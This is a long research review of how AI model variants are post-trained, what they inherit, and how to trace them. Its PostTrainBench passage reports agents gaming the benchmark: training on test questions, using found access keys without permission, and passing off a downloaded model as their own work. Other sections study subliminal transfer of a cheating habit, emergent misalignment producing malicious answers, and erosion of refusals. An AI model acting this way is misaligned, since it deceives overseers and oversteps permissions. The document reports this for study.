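| Average score | First run | Second run | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics | 66.8 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| code | 38.4 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| science, multiple choice | 74.6 | 74.8 | 75.6 |

The merged model beat both parents on all three. The final Think SFT model is also a merge, of two versions trained with different learning rates. But these parents had learned nearly the same things, and averaging them probably removed some of their random differences. Two specialists differ because they have learned different skills, so averaging them could remove some of what makes each one useful.

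The other option is distillation, in which each specialist writes answers in its own field and one student learns from all of them. With on-policy distillation, each specialist instead grades the student's own answers in its field. Teams can train the specialists in parallel and redo one without repeating the others. However, they have to pay for every specialist as well as the final student, and must decide which specialist should grade answers to a prompt that belongs to two fields. The student may also perform worse than each specialist in that specialist's field.

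Training one model on all fields at once avoids having to recombine specialist models. When the Olmo team trained separate models on chat, instructions or mathematics, each earned higher rewards in its own field than a model trained on the mixture, but the mixed model did about as well or better on the final tests. Training on instructions alone raised the IFEval score but lowered the AlpacaEval score, while mixed training raised IFEval about as much and kept AlpacaEval high. Specialists can therefore look better during training partly because they over-optimise their rewards.

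### Eighty routes from one base

The number of possible variants grows quickly even with few ingredients. Suppose a developer has four SFT datasets, three preference datasets and three reward set-ups, and can skip any stage. That gives five choices for the first stage and four for each of the others:

5 × 4 × 4 = 80

One route skips every stage and leaves the base model unchanged, and the other 79 alter it. If the developer can also change the order of the stages, 292 routes alter the base model. Each route could have several versions with different learning rates.

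A developer who always begins with SFT can rule out 15 of the 79 possible combinations. If the developer also follows Olmo's result and never goes from SFT straight to reinforcement learning, another 12 drop out, which leaves 52. These still require 4 SFT runs, 12 preference runs and 36 reinforcement learning runs, and the reinforcement learning runs are often the most expensive.

Most teams would instead keep only the best model after each stage, which takes 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 runs. But the best model after one stage may not be the best starting point for the next, as with Olmo's shorter answers. Keeping two models after preference tuning would reduce that risk and raise the total to 13 runs.

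Many of the finished variants would also be hard to tell apart. Different datasets often share prompts or contain answers from the same teacher. Reinforcement learning can also make models that start out different end up similar. On Omega, a mathematics test that Olmo's training targeted directly, models that began reinforcement learning after SFT scored about the same as those that began after DPO.

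How much two variants differ also depends on the test. Chang and colleagues ran the same tests on three variants of GLM-4.5-Air-Base from different developers.

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| GPQA | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| IFBench | 33.6 | 29.3 | 76.9 |
| simulated telecom service desk | 32.7 | 40.8 | 93.0 |
| creative writing | 60.3 | 45.4 | 53.0 |

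The variants differ little on science questions but very widely on telecom tasks. Amazon's team devoted much of its training to instructions and agent tasks, where its variant stands out.

### AI agents that design pipelines

AI agents can now choose a training pipeline and run it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model and ten hours on one H100 processor to raise the model's score on a test. The agents had internet access but no training data or starter code. They could use any method, but could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Pairing four base models with seven tests made 28 tasks.

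In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the Python programming of Gemma-3-4B. Claude found a public dataset and began SFT with an adapter on about 203,000 examples, but the run timed out after nearly six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a problem with a missing file, and the trained model scored 28.7 percent on a sample of the test. A final run on 30,000 examples reached 37.3 percent. Running Claude cost $4.62, and the processor cost at most $30.

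The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 across all tasks. The untuned base models averaged 7.5, or 18.1 with worked examples in the prompt, and the developers' tuned versions averaged 51.1. A good prompt alone could therefore have achieved much of the agents' gain. The agents did better on narrow targets, because they had to improve only one score, while the developers were training general assistants. On a test of calling software functions correctly, one agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent, compared with 67 percent for Google's tuned version.

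Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports a score of 36.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark. Its own system, which uses the open model GLM-5.2, scored 39.0, compared with 31.7 for the same model in an ordinary coding agent. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

TrainExplorer's gains come partly from trying more training strategies. Ordinary agents tend to begin with SFT and then adjust details. The Claude Code agent switched to a different strategy 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for TrainExplorer, which first consults a library of more than 300 papers. TrainExplorer also changes one part of the pipeline at a time, so that an improvement can be traced to a specific change. On the smallest base model, removing the library search lowered the score from 37.8 to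 32.5, and allowing several changes at once lowered it to 34.2.

*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang et al., 2026) makes the search more systematic. An agent first lists options for four parts of the recipe: where the data come from, how to process them, how to mix fields and how to train. It then proposes several combinations, and a statistical model trained on the results so far picks the most promising one to run next.

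With 20 hours on one processor, this method brought Qwen3-4B to an average of 53.8 across mathematics, coding and tool use, and science and health. An ordinary agent using the same model reached 40.8, and Alibaba's tuned version scored 69.5. The gap with Alibaba's version varied widely by skill. The automated variant scored higher on the programming test HumanEval (79.9 to 77.4) but far lower on the mathematics test AIME 2025 (3.3 to 53.3).

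Most of the advantage came from a reliable list of options and working code to run them. Without these, the score fell from 53.8 to 40.3. When the system kept both but drew its candidate recipes at random, it still reached 50.2, so a list of tested options may matter more than a clever agent.

Liu and colleagues also chose the best model by its scores on part of each test, then reported its score on the whole test, including those questions, so the final scores are probably a little too high. The rival agents could also check their progress on the tests, so the bias affects the comparison with Alibaba's version more than the comparison between agents.

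There is less evidence about reinforcement learning. In one of Liu and colleagues' searches, on HumanEval with a smaller Qwen model, better SFT data raised the score from 52.4 to 62.2, and GRPO with adjusted settings added only 2.4 more points. Chen, Yang and colleagues, in *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, object that SFT alone does well on existing benchmarks, which leaves agents' skill at reinforcement learning untested. They propose six tasks that require reinforcement learning. Agents may also get better at post-training with practice. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many post-training tasks for agents to learn from.

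A new variant for a narrow task can cost tens of dollars and need no expert. Clark, the newsletter writer and Anthropic co-founder, expects in *ImportAI 449* that agents will produce "ephemeral, custom AI systems" from open models when they need them. Automation has so far reduced the cost of specialised variants much faster than that of good general assistants, which are still far more expensive. Olmo's post-training occupied a cluster of 1,024 processors for about nine days, which comes to roughly $440,000 at $2 per processor-hour, not counting the longer run.

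Agents can also take shortcuts. Rank and colleagues found some agents training on test questions, using access keys they had found to generate data without permission, and downloading a finished tuned model to submit as their own work. The benchmark uses a model judge to detect forbidden data and swapped models, and gives any agent caught doing either the base model's score. Someone who asks an agent for a variant outside the benchmark has no such judge, and may publish the result with a false account of which model it came from.

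## What variants inherit from the base model and what fine-tuning changes

A variant starts with all of its parent's weights, and so with its abilities, habits and flaws. In *HuggingGraph* (2025), Rahman, Gao and Ji give this as a reason to map models' family trees, so that when someone finds a security flaw or a bias in one model, people can check its descendants next. They don't measure how often variants inherit flaws. But if most of a parent's behaviour survives fine-tuning, hundreds of thousands of variants may offer much less variety than you'd expect from so many models. Similar metadata can't show whether models behave alike, so researchers have compared their answers.

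### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, it was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choices.

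Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and unrelated models would pick them too. Ancestry still matters. A Meta model that handles images picked the same wrong answer as a related text-only Llama model 97 percent of the time. Across the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared architecture, which is an imperfect proxy for ancestry, added about 8 percentage points to the agreement, and a shared developer added about 7. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

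Models with separately trained bases can make very similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The likely causes include overlapping pretraining text, synthetic data from the same teachers and similar preference tuning, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

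Consulting several models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

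Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked whether a checker from a different family helps. If two models accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would both accept 4 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8 percent.

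Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, using one method of reading true-or-false verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 percent within families to 8.9 percent across them. With another method of reading the verdicts, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A developer choosing a model to check another should therefore consider its accuracy before its family.

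A model's family matters more when it grades other models during training or testing. Kim and colleagues used a model's answers as the answer key and found that the model overrated those less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. They also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' rankings were independent, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were probably weak and would rank low under any sensible ranking, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap.

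### Variety within one model and between models

Preference tuning affects the variety within one model's answers differently from the variety between models. In the earlier example, a model gave answer A 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent, so two of its answers matched 52 percent of the time. Tuning towards B made the model more repetitive. It then gave B 83 percent of the time, so two of its answers matched 72 percent of the time.

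Another developer tuned the same model towards A, and that variant gave B only 8 percent of the time. Answers from the two variants now match just 22 percent of the time, so the pair has become more varied even though each model has become more repetitive. Had both developers rewarded B, their models' answers would match 72 percent of the time. Whether preference tuning makes models more alike therefore depends on whether their developers reward the same things. Many do, since they download the same reward models and use the same few models as judges and teachers.

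There is some evidence that tuning makes individual models more repetitive. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wu and others, who found that a model's code varied less than the code it had learned from, and varied even less after RLHF. Changing the prompt or the sampling settings did not fix the problem.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much answers vary within one model and between models. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, then scored the answers' similarity with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Within one model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so switching models often added little more variety than asking the same one again. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged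 0.81. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

These scores exaggerate the problem, because answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores only with those of unrelated answers, which were 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so a real but smaller effect remains.

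The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a new sample of 750 answers from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5 percent compared time to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, and suitable prompts reliably increased variety. So the models can produce other answers but seldom do by default. Neither team collected answers from people. Kim and colleagues cite a separate experiment by Wenger and Kenett, in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

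### Subliminal learning

A variant can also acquire traits from its teacher through data that seem to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
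3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student made from the same base trains on the remaining lists by SFT, without the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

In one such experiment, reported in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student with a rank-1 adapter trained on 25,800 lists of numbers named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time. Training on lists of numbers could change this preference regardless of which teacher generated them, so researchers usually train control students on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

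Cloud and colleagues explained mathematically why this can happen. A toy model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the idea. Suppose its output on number prompts is a + b, its preference for cats is b, and both weights start at zero in the teacher and the student. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises its b to 1, which also raises its output on number prompts to 1. The student is then trained to match that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises each to ½. The student's preference for cats therefore rises from 0 to ½, even though its training data contained nothing about cats.

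A student with a different base might output a − b on numbers. Training it to output 1 raises a to ½ and lowers b to −½, which reduces its preference for cats.

The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the loss is half the squared difference, one step of training with learning rate η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this change by the teacher's, weight by weight, and adding up the results gives

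Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The sum can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training prompts are about. The argument requires both models to start from the same weights, because J depends on the starting weights. The argument guarantees only the direction of the change, and the change may be too small to notice.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the teacher's internal activity. The student learns a similar vector during training, and undoing that change removed more than half of the acquired preference. Different models represent concepts differently, which would explain why a vector that recognisably affects one model's number lists has little meaning in another.

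Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues conclude that it is an artifact of LoRA, because it peaked at an intermediate adapter rank, disappeared under full fine-tuning and often faded when the system prompt changed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues reply that each rank needs its own learning rate. Once they tuned it, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose, from 87 percent at rank 1 to 3 percent under full fine-tuning. High-rank adapters also acquired the preference when a penalty kept their weights small. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model. Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA is therefore too strong, and many variants use adapters anyway.

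The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting score from 27.3 to 59.8 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for the teacher. In another experiment, students trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game. They tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the untuned model and at most 7.3 percent for students of other teachers. A third teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students answered such prompts in French 23.5 percent of the time, but never did so when the prompt contained a man's name.

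Most of these results depended on giving the student the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the text alone. When trained only on text, the student needed 50 times as much data to pick up the French habit and showed it less often. Dubiński and colleagues note that commercial training sets are larger and more varied than theirs, and say they don't know how much transfer would occur in practice.

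### Whether teacher and student need the same base

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues got a similar result with letter counting, where a Nemotron student of the Qwen teacher scored 9.5 percent and its control scored 9.3 percent. But a failure between two quite different models doesn't show which shared property transfer depends on. Tang and colleagues varied the properties separately, using small Pythia models whose developers had released several versions, plus two that Tang and colleagues retrained themselves. The table shows how often a biased teacher's student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability in those cases.

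| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All five rows are well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared base, though a shared base makes it far stronger. "Starting weights" here means the random numbers from which pretraining began, so two models with the same starting weights are still different base models in the ordinary sense if they were trained on their data in a different order.

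This rule holds less well in on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades the student's own text. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base. Much of this transfer may not be subliminal, because a teacher that likes bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability even in text about something else, and the student can learn from that. When the researchers excluded animal names from the grading, a small Pythia model passed almost nothing to a larger one, but some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

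The risk is therefore greatest when the teacher and student share a base. This happens when a developer trains several specialists from one base and distils them into a single student, or trains a model on text from its own earlier version, as DeepSeek did with R1. Models with the same brand name don't necessarily share a base. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, for example, can't start from the same weights because they differ in size.

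Filtering the text may not stop students from picking up a teacher's preferences. In a related experiment that Feng and colleagues describe, a teacher with a hidden fondness for something, such as the United Kingdom, answered ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Rules and a model judge that knew the preference removed answers that referred to it. Students still picked it up, including some from other model families. Later researchers found faint traces of the preference in the remaining text that people and model judges could often spot, so the transfer across families probably happened because the screening missed them. Olmo 3's filters for a teacher's name and politics would not catch a preference passed on through lists of numbers.

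### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless datasets can unintentionally weaken its refusals, though less than harmful datasets do. A model fine-tuned on recipes, for example, might comply with dangerous requests it previously refused.

How much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals depends heavily on the kind of data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained adapters for seven chat models, three times on each dataset. Alpaca's instructions and answers weakened refusals in all 21 adapters, and the typical model complied with 22 percentage points more of the harmful requests. Dolly, another general instruction set, weakened refusals in 18 of 21 adapters, and a set of coding instructions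 in 15. Datasets for a single task mostly changed compliance by only a few points. One likely reason is that general instruction sets show the model complying with every kind of request, whereas a set of arithmetic problems teaches it nothing about how to treat requests in general.

Fine-tuning on single-task data can still make a model less safe. Training one OLMo 2 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised its compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 percentage points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in a Gemma and a Llama model after adapter training on GSM8K. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Full fine-tuning reduced safety more than adapter training did, and the fully fine-tuned models complied with 41 to 84 percent of harmful requests.

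As the title of the 2026 experiment indicates, a simple test of the models' internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after refusals had weakened, so the variants had kept their parent's ability to recognise harmful requests. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis fairly well, since refusal seems easier to change than the underlying knowledge.

Fine-tuning can also preserve or strengthen safeguards. *RefusalGuard*'s method kept much more of the models' safety while they learned the same mathematics. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two models to resist prompts designed to get around their safeguards. The training reduced the success rate of such prompts against the 8-billion-parameter model from 11.5 percent to between 2 and 3 percent.

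That improvement came with many more refusals of harmless requests. The same model refused 74 to 84 percent of harmless requests that resembled an attack, up from 20 to 22 percent, and about a third of plain harmless ones. In the 3-billion-parameter model, refusals of plain harmless requests rose from 5 percent to around half. A variant can therefore score better than its parent on a safety test and still be much worse to use, which gives people a reason to weaken its refusals again. Other people remove refusals deliberately, and the resulting variants circulate widely.

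### Emergent misalignment

Weakened refusals matter only when a user asks for something harmful, but fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to other requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security holes and did not warn the user about them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including one that advocated the eradication of humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

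Their controls suggest that the insecure code was not enough by itself to cause the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter, since the flaws could be the same whether or not the user had requested them.

The often-quoted rate of 20 percent comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing the results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6 percent on the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. Even 6 percent is alarming for a model trained only to write code.

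Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each open model on secure code and another on insecure code, then compared the two to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. Each model completed 240 sentences, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. Given the start of a sentence about being betrayed by someone the speaker had trusted, the DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

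GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both runs. They were DeepSeek-V3.1, whose score fell by 3.1 and 4.4 points relative to the secure version, and Qwen3-235B, whose score fell by 1.0 and 1.2. Three others showed a significant effect in one run, and seven in neither. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect. The sample included few very large models, so the apparent threshold at around 200 billion parameters is uncertain.

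The threshold also depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and others in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but showed it at a rate of about 42 percent after training on bad medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another experiment in which open models had rates well under 1 percent. A low rate after training on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to fine-tune on other datasets.

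Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared misaligned variants more systematically in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on subjects outside the training data. Variants with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often behaved badly in different ways, so a single score can hide which behaviours have gone wrong.

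For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no change in the behaviours tested. This is some of the best evidence that small updates leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged, because the controls had the same amount of training in the same subjects. But each run used only one random seed, and results can vary a lot between seeds.

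### Where the misalignment comes from and how to remove it

One explanation is that the misaligned behaviour already exists in the base model, and narrow training brings it out. Pretraining text contains villains as well as helpful experts, and a base model learns to write like all of them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of OpenAI models before and after fine-tuning. They found patterns for misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" that controlled the misalignment most strongly. Misalignment also appeared in models without safety training, so a loss of safeguards can't fully explain it.

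Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and weakening one brought a misaligned model almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text that activated these patterns, and found stories about villains and domination. If this account is right, variants of one base model inherit the same hidden tendency, and each variant's training data determines whether that tendency appears.

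Other researchers emphasise the intent implied by the training data, or features of the training process. These explanations could be partly compatible. For example, insecure code without a warning might imply a malicious author, which could strengthen a villainous persona. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation is based on different models, datasets and training settings, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

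The misbehaviour is often easy to reduce. Wang and colleagues restored alignment by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early usually works, because models learn the coding task before they become misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the skill by step 8 of 40, when its alignment was still close to that of the secure version. Across the seven affected runs, models had learned an average of 93 percent of the skill by the last safe point. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions outsiders can't inspect, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the performance.

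A model that behaves well in ordinary tests may still be misaligned. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes three remedies used in commercial training that lowered the overall rate of misalignment, but particular contexts, including some harmless prompts, could still trigger it.

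A remedy for one risk can also worsen another. Feng and colleagues note that a penalty for moving away from the original model can keep the effects of harmful training from spreading to other subjects, but in their own experiments, similar penalties made subliminal learning stronger. A developer who uses such a penalty when training on text from a model with the same base might therefore reduce the first risk and increase the second.

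Screening the training data has a more basic limit, because a dataset can cause misalignment even when every example in it looks innocent. Domingues and colleagues cite cases involving aesthetic preferences, and others involving harmless facts that together suggest a particular person. A filter that checks one example at a time will pass such data. To find out what training changed, a developer has to compare the finished variant with its parent on subjects the training data didn't cover.

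## How a variant can be traced to its base model

The easiest way to trace a variant is to read what its maker declared. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, uploaders can name a model's parent, or list the parents of a merge, in the base_model field of the text file behind the model's page. Unless the uploader specifies the relationship, the site infers whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. Declaring a parent is optional, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that no mechanism exists to verify the entry.

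Estimates of how many models declare a parent vary widely. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share below 30 percent. Rahman and colleagues found that 50,156 of 1.8 million models, or 2.79 percent, provided a model tree in June 2025. That figure must measure something narrower than the parent tag, because Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 declared links for fine-tunes alone two months later. Rahman and colleagues also collected links from the site's lists of derived models and searched model cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2". Their finished graph contains 305,636 variants, about 17 percent of all models on the site. Some models leave the parent field blank because they were trained from scratch and have no parent to declare.

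### How a family tree breaks

A missing parent tag can disconnect a model and all its descendants from the base model. In March 2025, the small Qwen variants that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs had no parent tag. DeepScaleR, a fine-tune of the smallest one, was correctly tagged with DeepSeek's model as its parent. But a program following the tags up from DeepScaleR would have stopped at DeepSeek's model, one step short of Qwen, and a search for all of Qwen's descendants would have missed both models.

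Tags can also be wrong. At that time, one Qwen model that handles images was tagged as its own parent, and the site listed Nvidia's 4-bit copy of DeepSeek-R1 as a fine-tune instead of a quantization. Even a correct tag stops working if the parent is removed from the site. Of the 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 were no longer there. When one of them, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, was removed, 3,038 references to it broke, and the team had to restore its place in the tree by hand.

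### The undisclosed base of Composer 2

Commercial products often have no public model page. When Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to VentureBeat, a developer discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's network traffic through his own computer and finding the model's ID in a request. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time.

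Cursor's Composer 2 is a variant of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing power on the model as Moonshot had, far more than an ordinary fine-tune uses.

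The secrecy did not breach the licence. Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor was using Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

### What the weights reveal

Anyone who can download two models can compare their weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so relatives lie close together. Horwitz and colleagues measure the distance between models with weights w₁ and w₂ as

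D = ‖w₁ − w₂‖²

which means subtracting each weight from its counterpart, squaring the differences and adding them up.

This comparison works partly because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons together with all their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. Two separately trained models will almost certainly have their neurons in different orders, so their weights will be far apart even if the models behave alike. A variant normally keeps its parent's order, but someone who wanted to hide its origin could shuffle its neurons without affecting its answers. A simple distance between the two models' weights would then no longer reveal the relationship.

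The distances between models show which ones are linked, but other evidence is needed to tell which came first. Suppose models A, B and C lie on a line, with B midway between A and C. A could be the base, with B as its child and C as its grandchild. The reverse order fits the distances equally well, and so does a tree in which A and C are both children of B.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) introduced MoTHer, an early method that identified which of two related models was the parent by using kurtosis, a measure of how often a set of numbers includes extreme values. MoTHer reconstructed a graph of more than 500 models. Horwitz and colleagues found that upload dates were more reliable. Among more than 400,000 declared parent-child pairs, the parent had the earlier date 99.73 percent of the time.

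The method behind the Model Atlas, a graph of models and the weight changes that connect them, combines the models' dates with the distances between their weights. Distance alone can be misleading, because variants trained from one model with slightly different settings can be closer to one another than to their parent. Successive versions from a single training run instead form a chain, in which each version is the parent of the next. If models with similar weights also have close dates, the method treats them as a chain, and otherwise as siblings. It also assumes that quantized copies have no children, which was true of 99.41 percent of them.

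The table shows the percentage of parents that each method identified correctly in three families.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always guessing the parent with the most children | 15.0 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
| MoTHer | 32.8 | 19.3 | 50.5 |
| Model Atlas | 78.9 | 80.4 | 85.1 |
| Model Atlas without the rule for quantized copies | 70.6 | 36.6 | 84.9 |

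The rule for quantized copies made the most difference in the Llama family, probably because many near-copies of the same model are almost equally close to any child. The method needs weights from only about 100 neurons per model, so it can process thousands of models.

These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on undocumented models. The correct answers came from declared links, so the test covered only models whose makers had named a parent. Upload dates are also weak evidence in a dispute, because if someone copies a private model and publishes the copy first, the original will look like the child.

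### Finding the order from training traces

Ogawa and colleagues recover the direction of descent without weights or dates. Their method, TRACE, needs log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a supplied answer. Fine-tuning on a task raises these values for the task's training examples, and models derived from the fine-tuned one tend to inherit the increase.

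For each task, TRACE subtracts the possible parent's average log-likelihood from the possible child's. If the first model really is the parent, one difference should be large and positive, for the task that produced the child, and the rest should be close to zero. The main version of the method scores each ordered pair of models as

score = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest differences and δ_min is the lowest.

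Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics, raising its log-likelihood on mathematics by 0.5, and then fine-tunes the result on translation, raising its log-likelihood on translation by 0.4. The mathematics model's score as the parent of the translation model is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. The base model's score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, because two tasks separate it from the translation model. The score for the wrong direction, with the translation model as the parent of the mathematics model, is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. TRACE then picks the tree with the highest total score.

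| Possible tree | Total score |
|---|---|
| base → mathematics model → translator | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| both models directly from the base | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |
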